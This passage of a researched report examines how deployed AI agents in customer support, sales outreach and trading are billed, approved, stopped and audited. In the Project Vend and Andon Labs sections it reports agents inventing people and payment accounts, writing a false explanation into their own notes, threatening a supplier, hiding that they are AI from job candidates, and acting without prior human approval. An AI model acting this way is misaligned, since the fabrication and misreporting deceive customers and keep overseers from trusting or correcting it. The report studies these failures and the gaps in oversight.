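| The customer gave up | 9 | Resolved | The order is unchanged; the customer later phones, emails or disputes the card payment |
| The customer accepted a wrong answer | 6 | Resolved | The transcript conflicts with the policy in force that day; the shop later rejects the return |
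| The customer asked for staff or reported failure | 30 | Unresolved | The request or feedback is in the transcript |

The shop probably already has all these records, but in different places. The support platform has the transcripts, the order system has the returns, and the payment company has the card disputes. Somebody has to match them by customer and order number, then wait for problems to appear. A check after a week would find some of the nine who gave up but none of the six with the wrong return date, who would still think they had plenty of time. Those six would find out a month or more later, when the shop refused their returns, and the staff handling the returns might never look at the original chat.

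Reading transcripts is faster, provided the reader has the policy to hand. An employee who read ten of the 70 "resolved" conversations, chosen at random, would have a 38% chance of picking none of the six with wrong answers. Searching every transcript for mentions of returns would work better here, since all six customers received the same wrong date, but somebody would first have to suspect a problem with returns.

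The failures also make the agent look cheaper than it is. At the prices used earlier, each conversation counted as resolved saves the shop £2, or £140 for all 70. If all 15 customers with unsolved problems came back and staff dealt with them at £3 each, the saving would fall by £45 to £95. If they never came back, the accounts would show the full £140, and the shop might not connect the loss of those customers with the agent.

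### Paying per resolution

Software companies used to charge for support tools by employee or by conversation. In July 2026 Salesforce began selling a ready-made support agent, Help Agent, for $2 per resolution. It promised not to charge if the customer asks for a person or "walks away unhappy". It also said Agentforce, the platform behind the product, had handled 4.3 million inquiries on Salesforce's own help site and resolved 70% of them. Salesforce didn't explain in the announcement how it counted those resolutions.

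The billing rule appears in Martin, in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, which quotes Prasad Raje, the Salesforce executive in charge of the product. A conversation is a billable resolution if it meets three conditions:

1. The customer and the agent have exchanged at least two turns of messages.
2. The customer's last feedback is not explicitly negative.
3. The customer has not asked for a person, or has ended with explicitly positive feedback.

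A customer who stops replying can satisfy all three. If the customer has exchanged more than two turns with the agent, Salesforce counts the inquiry as resolved after two hours of silence in a chat, or ten minutes on a voice call, and charges $2. Martin asked about a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor. Raje replied that Salesforce cannot see why a customer closed a tab or what they did next. The promise about unhappy customers therefore applies only to those who say they are unhappy.

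Under this rule, the shop would pay $140 for its 100 conversations, assuming they were all long enough. Of that, $110 would be for solved problems and $30 for the nine customers who gave up and the six who got the wrong date. Salesforce would therefore earn as much from a customer who silently gave up as from one whose problem was solved. The rule is still an improvement on Salesforce's older price of $2 per conversation, which would have cost the shop $200 and included the 30 conversations that visibly failed. Salesforce also has a longer-term reason to solve problems, because a shop that loses customers may not renew its contract.

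Both companies' figures look better when a customer quietly gives up, because Salesforce earns $2 and the shop avoids £3 of staff time. If the shop made the button for reaching a person harder to find, the resolution rate would probably rise and staff costs fall, even though the agent hadn't improved. No evidence here suggests that Salesforce encourages this, but nobody could detect it from the bill.

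Other definitions catch more failures. SparrowDesk, a smaller support platform, also charges for "assumed" resolutions, in which the customer stops replying, but it cancels the resolution if the customer writes again within 24 hours. That would catch a failure if the customer tried the agent's advice the same evening and wrote back that it didn't work, but not if the customer discovered the wrong return date a month later.

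Salesforce can give a business that disputes its bill full transcripts and a session count. Raje said these are for checking that Salesforce applied its rules correctly. The transcripts can show whether a shopper asked for a person, but only the business can tell whether the answer matched its policy. Info-Tech Research Group, which advises technology buyers, recommends that companies write their own definition of resolution before signing, based on repeat contacts, completed tasks and later correction work, and then compare their figure with the supplier's. Mansfield, a contract adviser, suggests putting the definition in the order form, along with billing reports and a remedy if the reported rate doesn't match customers' experience. Buyers should settle this early because they have to order at least 1,000 resolutions at a time.

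### Who answers for a wrong answer

A company can owe far more than $2 for a wrong answer, as a Canadian tribunal showed in Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024). In November 2022, after his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. But Air Canada didn't give the reduction for completed trips, as stated on a page the chatbot linked to. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, and Air Canada refused his application.

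Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that a customer had no reason to know that one part of the website was more reliable than another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

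The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information, whereas an agent might also have issued the refund. The reasoning still fits IMDA's position that the deployer remains accountable. A deployer that wants to avoid such claims has to check what its agent tells people, even if correct information appears elsewhere on its site.

The case also depended on a screenshot of the chat that Moffatt had kept. In February 2023, an Air Canada employee conceded that the chatbot's words were misleading. Until Moffatt applied for the refund, the conversation would have looked like a success, because the customer had asked a question, received a clear answer and left. If it had lasted two turns, Salesforce's billing rule would have counted it as resolved. Most people who receive a wrong answer don't keep a screenshot or go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars, so a company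 can be legally responsible for many errors it never hears about.

### Why companies withdraw agents

Sinch, which sells messaging and voice services to businesses, commissioned a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries in January and February 2026. In the resulting report, *Production is where the real story starts* (2026), 74% of organisations that had deployed a customer-facing AI agent said they had shut one down or rolled it back because of a governance failure. The most common reason, at 31%, was exposure of personal data. Another 22% blamed false statements by the agent or risk to the brand, and 16% cited a lack of auditability, meaning they couldn't diagnose what had gone wrong.

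Sinch describes the last figure as 16% of rollbacks, but its table of answers shows that it is a share of all respondents to the question. Among companies that had withdrawn an agent, the share is closer to 23%. These companies could switch the agent off but lacked the records to explain what it had done, so they had no good way to tell whether a repaired version was safe to put back.

Among organisations that called their safeguards fully mature, the rate of withdrawals was even higher, at 81%. In a press release, Sinch (2026) quotes its product chief, Daniel Morris, in support of two different explanations. Morris first argues that if governance were the solution, the most mature teams would withdraw fewer agents, and later says the most advanced organisations are "seeing failures sooner". The first suits Sinch's business, because the company goes on to argue that companies need better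 communications infrastructure, which it sells. The same pitch appears on the cover of Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox*.

The second explanation is more plausible. A company that never compares its agent's answers with its policies has little reason to withdraw the agent. Salesforce's May survey also supports this explanation, since companies with above-average oversight were less likely to have discovered an agent exceeding its limits only after a serious error. But there are other possible causes. Sinch asked whether a company had *ever* withdrawn an agent, and companies with mature safeguards may have run more agents for longer. In financial services, Sinch found that companies with the most mature safeguards were also the furthest along in deployment. Some companies may also have built their safeguards after a failure.

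IT Brew's *AI customer communications agents have a governance problem* notes that companies judged for themselves whether their safeguards were "mature". They also rated their own readiness, and 90% were confident in it, yet 75% of the confident companies had withdrawn an agent, almost the same as the overall rate. Confidence was therefore a poor guide to a company's record, and a claim to mature safeguards may not be a much better one. The gap of seven percentage points is also too small to settle the argument.

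Better evidence would be the number of faults per thousand conversations and the time taken to find each one. Currently, a company that spots a wrong return date within an hour and takes its agent offline for the afternoon gives Sinch the same answer as one that exposes customers' data for six months before anyone notices.

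## Sales: HubSpot's agents and a shop run by Claude

Unlike a support agent, which waits for a customer to write, a sales agent writes first, often to people who have never dealt with the company. Someone who gets a misleading email from a stranger can simply delete it, so the company may hear about even fewer mistakes than it does in customer service.

HubSpot sells software that companies use to keep records of their customers and sales. Its manuals explain in detail how to set up a sales agent but contain little about how well the agent works. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude run a small shop and published what went wrong. Their experiment shows in more detail the business decisions agents make.

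### From a signal to a meeting

Suppose the invented online shop wants to sell lamps in bulk to hotels. According to HubSpot's *Set up and use the prospecting agent*, a guide updated in October 2026, an employee first creates a "play", which tells the agent whom to approach and what the shop sells. The work then goes as follows:

1. The agent finds prospects. It watches the kinds of company the employee has chosen for signs that they might buy, such as news of funding or a new product. When a hotel group announces an expansion, the agent suggests its purchasing manager as a contact.
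2. It researches the contact, using up to a year of the shop's own records of calls, meetings, page views and opened emails.
3. It writes a series of emails. The employee can fix the sequence in advance or let the agent adapt each message to what the manager does.
4. It sends the emails, with or without a person's approval, at times when people are most likely to open them.
5. If the manager replies, the agent stops and a salesperson takes over.
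6. If the manager books a meeting through a link in the email, the outreach also ends.

Employees can also let the agent take on contacts automatically, for example when someone fills in a form or views a certain web page. The emails come from an employee's own address, so the purchasing manager may not realise that a program wrote them.

### Approving and stopping HubSpot's agents

Staufer and colleagues reviewed public documents up to the end of 2025 and found that HubSpot's agents, then sold as Breeze, required approval for their actions by default. The person configuring an agent could change that setting. An agent triggered by an event or a change in the data could also run in the background without approval, which put it at L5.

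Human approval is optional in HubSpot's newer documentation. For the prospecting agent, the employee chooses "Review emails" or "Send without review", and the October guide doesn't specify a default. For other agents, HubSpot's *Use assistants and agents in Breeze studio*, from April 2026, describes a switch that makes automated workflows wait for a person's approval before an agent changes customer records.

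One approval may cover several emails. Adobe's *Outbound Workflows* describes a similar product in which approving the drafts for a prospect starts the whole sequence and queues the emails for sending.

Without review, an agent's mistake can spread quickly. The May 2026 version of HubSpot's *Set up and use the prospecting agent* gives a limit of 1,000 emails a day. HubSpot's *Run agents using workflows* explains that a workflow can start an agent up to 500 times a day and pass its output straight to later steps. If the agent misclassifies a customer, the workflow may send that customer the wrong series of messages.

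Staufer and colleagues listed Breeze among four products, out of 30, whose agents ran by themselves with no documented way to stop them. HubSpot has since documented some controls, including a button that turns a workflow off, shown in *Create workflows in Agent Hub* (updated in November 2026). According to the May guide, an administrator can turn off the prospecting agent for a whole company only by removing every user's permission or switching off four general AI settings, which may disable other AI features too. Neither page explains what happens to a run already under way. *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks*, a review by the security company Adversa AI, concludes that nobody can stop an individual agent while it is running.

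Correcting the agent's mistakes is also difficult, because HubSpot applies changes to a play only to new contacts. Suppose the agent approaches 40 new people each working day and tells hotels that the shop gives a 30% trade discount, when the real figure is 10%. If a salesperson discovers the mistake in a meeting two weeks later, 400 people may have received the offer. The salesperson can add the right figure to the play, but the agent will continue to use the old version for those 400. Staff can remove people by hand only if they enrolled them by hand, though the shop could set up a workflow to remove the rest.

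HubSpot's *Run agents and review output*, from September 2026, describes an inbox where customers can see each agent run's status, who or what started it, the reasoning steps and the sources behind the output. A reviewer could use these to find out where a false claim came from. HubSpot also offers a command-line tool that lets agents work on customer records, and says the tool keeps a local log of destructive operations, such as deletions. The tool can also preview a change before making it, which is more useful than a log if the change would be hard to reverse.

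There is less public evidence of testing. Staufer and colleagues found that PacketLabs had carried out a penetration test, in which hired testers try to break into a system, but that HubSpot had published neither the method nor the results. Adversa AI reports that PacketLabs found low overall risk. Such a test can show whether an outsider could steal the shop's customer list, but it wouldn't reveal that the agent is offering hotels the wrong discount. HubSpot now also publishes model cards, which, according to HubSpot's *Agent Builder*, explain how its AI features work, what data they use and what safeguards they have.

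### What companies report about sales agents

HubSpot's performance page shows enrolments, emails delivered, opened and clicked, replies, and meetings booked. The false 30% discount would probably increase replies and meetings, because more purchasing managers would respond to a better offer. The agent would look most successful while the mistake was spreading, and the salesperson would have to tell each hotel in person that the discount was not available.

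Unsubscribes and spam reports would give some idea of how many people the emails annoy. HubSpot has this information, since its agent can't email people who have unsubscribed or marked earlier emails as spam, but the list of outcomes includes neither. HubSpot charges when the agent writes outreach for a lead, whether or not the lead replies.

One of HubSpot's safeguards limits cold emails to three per person in 90 days if the person shows no interest. HubSpot says this protects the sender's reputation, because repeated unwanted emails make later ones less likely to arrive. The May guide states in one place that the limit applies regardless of custom instructions, but in another that users may override it at their own risk. In the October guide, HubSpot promises only that an agent that plans its own emails will keep to the maximum number of emails, and the minimum gap between them, that the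 user's company has set.

HubSpot's *Meet Agent Hub and Agent Builder* illustrates a problem with using several agents with the example of a sales agent approaching a customer in the same week that a service agent is handling that customer's complaint, with neither agent aware of the other. PPC Land (2026) dates the announcement to 23 July 2026. HubSpot had a reason to stress the problem because it was promoting a product meant to solve it, but its customers are the companies most likely to have experienced it.

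The announcement also includes a success story about research rather than outreach. Ignite Reading, a tutoring programme, built an agent that looks up school districts' calendars, which HubSpot says saves more than 350 hours a year. The customer complaints reported in the trade press were about data. CMSWire reported that HubSpot reversed a planned policy on data enrichment (adding outside information to customer records) after a backlash in July 2026.

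Salesforce has less of a track record with sales agents. ITWeb (2026) reported that its new agents included Piper, which responds to potential buyers who make contact first, and Hunter, which approaches potential buyers itself. Hunter was still in a pilot, and Salesforce expected to release it in November 2026. ITWeb gave no results for either agent. There is still little independent evidence that outreach agents bring in more business than they drive away.

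### Project Vend: a fridge in the office

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes a shop in the company's San Francisco office that consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for paying. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran it for about a month. Claudius had instructions to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

The agent could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging app. It also had an email tool for contacting wholesalers and asking for physical help, but the tool didn't send real emails. Andon Labs' staff played the wholesalers without telling the model, and they restocked the fridge for an hourly fee.

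Ground News' *Here's What Happened when AI Was Put in Charge*, a summary of press coverage, puts the shop's loss at nearly 20% of its value. The steepest fall came when Claudius sold cubes of tungsten, a heavy metal, for less than it had paid. An employee had asked for one as a joke, others then asked for them too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost.

Claudius also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which sell online for $15, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It gave discount codes to people who argued for them and gave away some items, including a tungsten cube. After an employee pointed out that 99% of its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, it announced that it would stop using discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

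Some errors involved invented facts. For a time, Claudius told customers to send money to a made-up account on Venmo, a payment app. On 31 March 2025 it described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah", a nonexistent person at Andon Labs. When an Andon Labs employee corrected it, it threatened to find another supplier. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

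Claudius then wrote in its notes that it had met the security team and learned that somebody had modified it to believe it was human, as an April Fool's joke. The meeting never happened, so an investigator who relied on the notes would have found a false explanation. Anthropic still doesn't know what triggered the episode.

### Phase two: more tools and an AI manager

Anthropic published a second report, *Project Vend* (2025), in December. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 ran the business, which expanded to New York and London. The agent now had customer records, a web browser, payment links and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. It still couldn't make payments, so a person had to check every purchase.

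Anthropic also added two agents. One designed and ordered merchandise such as T-shirts. The other, named Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and set targets for Claudius. In one message it reported sales of $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000 and put the gap at $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. Anthropic published the message without mentioning the mistake.

The business improved, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic largely credits a simple procedure that required Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The AI chief executive contributed less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved roughly eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it denied. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the whole sale. Anthropic says both agents ran on the same underlying model and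 shared many of the same weaknesses, so using one to supervise the other was of limited help.

People noticed most of the errors in the two reports:

| Error | Who noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Staff discount for nearly every customer | An Anthropic employee | The agent ended discounts, then resumed them within days |
| Invented payment account | Anthropic doesn't say | The agent stopped using it after a time |
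| Invented contact at Andon Labs | An Andon Labs employee | The agent threatened to change supplier |
| Promise to deliver in person | Anthropic employees | The agent returned to normal after inventing an explanation |
| Contract to sell onions in January at a fixed price, which US law bans | Another employee in the chat | The agents cancelled the plan |
| Offer to hire a guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage | Another employee in the chat | The agent withdrew and referred the matter to the AI chief executive |
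| An employee declared chief executive after an unproven claim about votes | The project's overseers | They took back control |
| Two agents exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence" all night | Staff, the next morning | Anthropic changed the instructions |

Several of these corrections depended on someone other than the customer seeing the conversation. The employee who asked for the onion contract had no reason to object to it, and both agents approved it. The correction came from another employee who happened to know about the Onion Futures Act of 1958. When an agent sends a private sales email, no third person would be there to notice a mistake.

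Anthropic then gave *Wall Street Journal* reporters their own installation to test. The reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Anthropic had added no new defences against such manipulation for phase two. All these models date from 2025, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often current models would make the same mistakes.

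### A shop and a café with human staff

Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Claude. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reported that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna chose the stock, set prices and hired staff, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*.

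Luna ordered too many candles early on, a mistake that Bloomberg used in the title of *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). A Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, adds that the shop had lost about $13,000 and that Luna had scheduled too few staff for a busy weekend, then changed the schedule after discussing it with the team. Luna calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, half of it for rent.

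The same summary describes job interviews in which Luna didn't always disclose that it was an AI. Luna told one candidate that it had no face only after the candidate noticed that the interviewer's camera was off. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists more serious problems, including false statements about the shop, surveillance of employees and an attempt to hire somebody in Afghanistan. The OECD labels the entry's summary AI-generated, so it is a weak source by itself.

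In the blog post *On Running a Real Business*, Luna wrote that no human had approved in advance its orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, its deals with artists or its changes to staff schedules. When a checkout tool broke, Luna reported the fault to its "Board". Luna has invented facts about its shop, so its account of its own independence is unreliable. Andon Labs would need to publish the traces to settle the matter.

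People retain some control over the staff's jobs. Fortune (2026) reported that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. In August, Barmann (2026) reported in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that Luna had decided to dismiss one of them. Barmann sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market the startup. Slashdot's summary of the visit a month later describes no customers in the shop and a business losing money fast.

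In Stockholm, an agent named Mona runs a café for Andon Labs. *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes its first two weeks favourably. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' description of what Mona ordered. Mona bought 120 eggs although the café had no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the baristas pointed out that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed its strangest purchases to customers on a shelf called the "Hall of Shame".

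Andon Labs' founders wrote that they wanted to run such businesses first "while monitoring every interaction, analyzing the traces". A trace of the egg order would show a valid purchase, and only someone who knew the café had no stove would spot the mistake.

### What outsiders can learn

HubSpot's agents and Claude, in running its shops, make some of the same decisions about whom to deal with, what to offer and what to promise. Outsiders know about the tungsten cubes and the eggs because Anthropic and Andon Labs chose to publish them. A company that uses HubSpot may have equally detailed records of its agent's emails, but it has little reason to publish the embarrassing ones. Each recipient sees only the emails sent to them, so a hotel manager can't tell whether the 30% discount was a one-off error or went to 400 people.

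The experiments probably exaggerate some problems, because Anthropic's employees were trying to trick the agent, which a purchasing manager would have little reason to do. But the employees knew they were dealing with an AI and could discuss its odd behaviour with colleagues, so they were better placed than most customers to catch mistakes.

Anthropic doesn't say how many customers received the invented Venmo details, how long the agent gave them out or whether anyone lost money. Its reports also can't include errors that nobody noticed. In September 2026, Slashdot reported that Andon Labs was opening up its platform, so other companies may soon run similar businesses without publishing anything about them.

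## Trading: Robinhood's agents and the Lobstar Wilde transfer

Trading agents leave better records than sales agents because brokers have to record every order and anyone can look up a cryptocurrency transfer on a public ledger. These records show what an agent did with the money but not why, and they don't prevent bad trades.

Robinhood, a US brokerage app with 28.7 million funded customers, began letting AI agents trade for them in 2026. The same year, an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which had its own cryptocurrency wallet, tried to give a stranger about $300 but transferred its entire holding of one token.

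### What Robinhood's agents can see and do

Robinhood opened its platform to outside agents on 27 May (Robinhood, 2026). A customer connects an agent such as Claude or ChatGPT through MCP and puts money into a separate account. The agent can trade only with that money, which limits what it can lose, but it can read the account numbers, balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*. Once this information reaches the AI provider, the provider's terms govern it.

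An early version of Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists ten tools. Seven look up information, such as prices or past orders. Of the other three, one simulates an order and returns any warnings, one places an order, and one cancels an open order. Nothing in the list requires the agent to simulate an order before placing it.

Robinhood's agents could trade only shares at first. Finder, a comparison site, reports that they can now trade options and cryptocurrency too. They still can't transfer cryptocurrency, so an agent could make bad trades but couldn't give its cryptocurrency to a stranger.

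In September, Robinhood (2026) announced agents built into its app, for people who don't want to connect one themselves. The customer names the agent, chooses a model and writes instructions in ordinary language. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which customers could choose from two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic, and could limit how much the agent traded at a time. Robinhood also plans a feature called Loops, which will repeat an instruction around the clock until the customer turns it off.

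### Fifty purchases in fifty minutes

One of Robinhood's sample instructions tells the agent to buy $100 of a share every time its price falls 2% or more in a day. Most people would probably mean one purchase a day. Suppose a customer deposits $5,000, gives the agent this instruction and has it check the price every minute. The share opens 2.5% down and stays there. An agent that buys at every check would spend the whole $5,000 in 50 minutes.

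None of the orders would fail, because the account has the money and the price is down by more than 2%. Robinhood sends a notification for each trade and shows every trade in a live activity feed, so the customer would receive 50 accurate messages. If they were in a meeting with their phone off, they wouldn't see any of them until afterwards.

Requiring approval would catch the mistake early, since a second identical request within a minute looks odd. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* confirms that the in-app agents ask for approval before each trade by default. The customer can switch this off, which moves the agent from L4 to L5. Finder reports that some customers don't yet have the approval setting for outside agents, which is still rolling out. Those customers can tell the agent to ask first, but they then depend on it following that instruction, as the invented shop depended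 on its agent obeying the £50 refund cap.

The customer can also disconnect the agent with one tap, which prevents further purchases but doesn't undo earlier ones. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* sets out the terms for an employee test of the in-app agent, and the public terms may differ. Under the test terms, agents could run tasks as often as every minute. Pausing an agent didn't cancel orders that Robinhood had already received, and trades were final. The customer in the example could still sell the shares at the current price, but would lose $200 if that price had fallen 4% below what the agent paid.

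Robinhood promised in its launch announcement that customers would keep oversight of their agents "24/7". The disclosures at the bottom of the same page warn that AI-driven strategies can move quickly and "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". The warning is more realistic for a customer who has turned approvals off, because oversight then depends on how soon they look at their phone.

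### What other brokers ask customers to approve

Finder's *What happens to your money* compares the published terms of several companies that offer trading agents or similar tools. The companies ask for consent at different points.

| Product | What the customer approves or sets | Other safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, in-app agent | Each trade, unless the customer turns approval off | Separate account |
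| Robinhood, outside agent | Each trade, if the customer has the setting | Separate account |
| Public | Each agent, before it goes live | All actions stay inside the broker's own system |
| SoFi's Composer | The trading rules, in advance | Customers can test the rules on past prices |
| Coinbase for Agents | Limits on capital, assets and trade size | Separate sub-account |

Approving an agent once is a much weaker safeguard than approving each order. A customer at Public might approve "buy $100 every time the price falls 2%" without imagining 50 purchases. SoFi's test on past prices would probably show the repeated buying before any money was at stake. A daily limit on total spending would also help, but a cap on the size of each trade, as at Coinbase, would not, since every purchase is only $100.

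A broker could also require customers to approve every order, with no option to turn this off. Customers would then catch the repeated purchases if they kept reading the requests, but the requirement would defeat the purpose of an agent that trades while its owner sleeps.

Finder found that every platform leaves the risk of investment decisions with the customer. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which protects customers when a US broker fails and their assets go missing, doesn't cover an unwanted trade at a solvent broker.

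### Who can find out why an agent traded

Robinhood says that if a customer disputes a trade, its support team can compare exactly what the customer asked the agent to do with what the agent did. That would be an advantage over the invented shop, where nobody compared the refund with the policy. But Robinhood also says it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents.

The promise is easier to believe for the in-app agents. Under the employee test terms, Robinhood logged each tester's prompts, the agent's output and memory, and the actions it took. With an outside agent, the customer types the instruction into Claude or ChatGPT, and Robinhood receives only the tool calls that follow. It would see 50 orders for $100 and perhaps some price checks. Unless the agent or the customer passed on the original instruction, support staff couldn't tell whether the orders came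 from a misunderstanding or the customer wanted to buy every minute.

In the test terms, Robinhood also warned customers against making complaints through the agent's chat, because the agent doesn't record them as complaints or pass them on. A customer who told the agent to stop buying the same thing repeatedly might well think they had complained to Robinhood.

### How much agents trade

By late September, customers had opened more than 150,000 agent accounts. A month later, Robinhood's third-quarter results (Robinhood, 2026) put the total at about 200,000, or 0.7% of its funded customers. These accounts had traded over $1.6 billion since launch, an average of $8,000 per account over five months. Robinhood's customers traded $992 billion of shares in the third quarter alone, so agents still make up a tiny part of its trading.

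Robinhood also announced in September that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. Most of these uses can't be trades, although Roberts describes them as transactions, because the whole $1.6 billion would then cover only one day's trades at about $53 each. Most are probably requests for prices and balances. At about 200 per account per day, there are far too many for a customer to read, but a reviewer would look at them to find out what the agent knew when it traded.

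Other brokers expect faster growth. Neil McDonald, US chief executive of the trading platform Moomoo, estimated in *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* (Hindustan Times) that agents could carry out about 20% of Moomoo's trading volume by the end of 2026. Moomoo benefits if customers believe this. Robinhood has a similar interest in agents that trade often, since 61% of its third-quarter revenue came from transactions.

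### Whether agents make money

The Hindustan Times article also describes traders who are pleased with their agents. Dean Ahrens, a 19-year-old investor, uses one to search options data for large, aggressive trades and follow them. Ahrens said the account had grown from $3,000 to $8,000 in a few months, with a return of over 500% on one trade. A strategy with returns that large can also lose the whole stake on a trade, and people who have lost money are less likely to talk to a reporter.

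Nof1, an AI research company, ran a more informative test in October and November 2025. It gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives without human help for about two and a half weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and a DeepSeek model about 5%, while the other four lost roughly 30% to 60%. All six models are now out of date, and luck could explain the ranking because each model had only one account and the test was so short.

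Nof1's findings about wording may last longer. It reported that small changes to the prompt could change how a model traded. For instance, when a prompt listed prices from newest to oldest, some models read them in the opposite order even though the prompt stated the order. This mistake makes a falling price look like a rising one. The resulting trades are still valid, so a customer would have to read the prompt and the model's reasoning to find the cause.

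### What regulators have told brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), covered AI agents for the first time in its 2026 oversight report. FINRA defines them as systems that can autonomously perform and complete tasks for a user. It warns that they may act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended or authorised, and reason through so many steps that the outcome becomes hard to trace. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* adds that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. A junior trader told to buy on every 2% fall, for example, would probably ask what "every" meant.

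Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a law firm's summary, says FINRA suggests that brokers monitor generative AI by logging prompts and outputs, recording which model version they used and when, and having people check regularly for errors and bias. These steps would produce much of what an investigator needs. But the advice concerns AI that brokers use, and it fits poorly when the customer brings the agent and another company stores the prompts.

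FINRA has not announced separate rules for agents. Its chief information officer, Steve Randich, told a conference in October that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. He also said firms need people who are accountable for AI processes and look at the results, and that this will matter more as agents become more autonomous.

Some members of Congress doubt that the existing rules settle the matter. In a letter of 23 June 2026, Foster, Sherman and five other House members sent the SEC 13 questions and requested answers by 31 July (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked whether a broker's duties change when a customer uses an outside agent, and whether an agent or its developer might have to register as a broker or adviser. They also asked whether the SEC had required or recommended safeguards such as order size limits, approval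 of trades and transaction logs.

The blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) reported finding no public reply by 13 August. In October the director of the SEC's Investment Management Division told investment advisers not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands", and said that guidance might come too late and cover too little (Jarvis, 2026, *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance*). These remarks were for advisers, who face different rules from brokers, but they don't suggest that detailed guidance for either group is close.

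### Which duties apply when the agent decides

SEC rules require a broker to record the terms of each customer order, when it arrived, and when and at what price it was executed, and to keep these records for at least three years. An order from an agent needs the same record as one a customer enters by hand. In the example, the broker would have 50 complete records, but if the agent were an outside one, none would contain the instruction behind the purchases.

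Brokers with direct access to an exchange must also check orders before they reach the market. The SEC's market access rule requires them to have automatic controls that reject orders that exceed set credit limits or whose size or price looks like an error. These controls would probably stop an agent that tried to buy $5 million of shares with $5,000, but they are not designed to block a $100 purchase that the customer can afford.

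The broker's duty to supervise agents is less clear. FINRA requires brokers to supervise their staff and others who work for them. That doesn't include customers or, on the face of it, customers' agents. Brokers must still watch for market manipulation, whether a person or an agent placed the orders. Robinhood's test terms made users responsible for any manipulative pattern in their agent's trading, even if they hadn't intended it, but a contract with customers doesn't remove the broker's duties to regulators.

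The largest dispute is likely to be over whether agents give financial advice. The SEC's Regulation Best Interest requires a broker that recommends a trade or strategy to an ordinary investor to act in that investor's best interest. Roberts reports Robinhood's view that hosting agents is not financial advice, and that acting on an agent's suggestions is like asking the internet or a friend.

That argument is fairly strong for an outside agent, because Robinhood provides only the trading tools. It is weaker for the in-app agents, because Robinhood chooses which models to offer, supplies the tools and data, and markets the result as a way to develop "powerful strategies". No court or regulator has yet decided the question in a published ruling on these products, so a customer who loses money can't be sure how it would be resolved.

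### Agents that move together

Customers would miss some risks even if they each watched their own agent closely. Foster and Sherman warn that agents trained on similar data may respond alike to the same signal, which could make prices swing more sharply. In April 2025, the Bank of England warned of a similar risk from AI in trading more generally, saying that firms could take increasingly similar positions and react alike in a crisis, making the shock worse.

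Agents could move in or out of an asset together without the conferring that Roberts imagines. Thousands of customers could choose the same model, give it much the same instruction and have it check the market at the same time each morning. If 200,000 agents each sold $2,000 of the same share, they would sell $400 million of it. That could overwhelm trading in a small company's shares, though the market could absorb it for one of the largest companies.

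Each customer would see one reasonable sale in response to bad news, and a trace of the agent's run would show nothing wrong. The broker could see the pattern across customers, because all the orders pass through its systems, and so could the exchanges and FINRA, which already search trading data for anomalies. The model provider might see that many agents were reasoning alike but not how many of the resulting orders were executed. Because agents trade so little at Robinhood, this is mostly a future risk, unless growth elsewhere is closer to Moomoo's forecast.

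### How Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens
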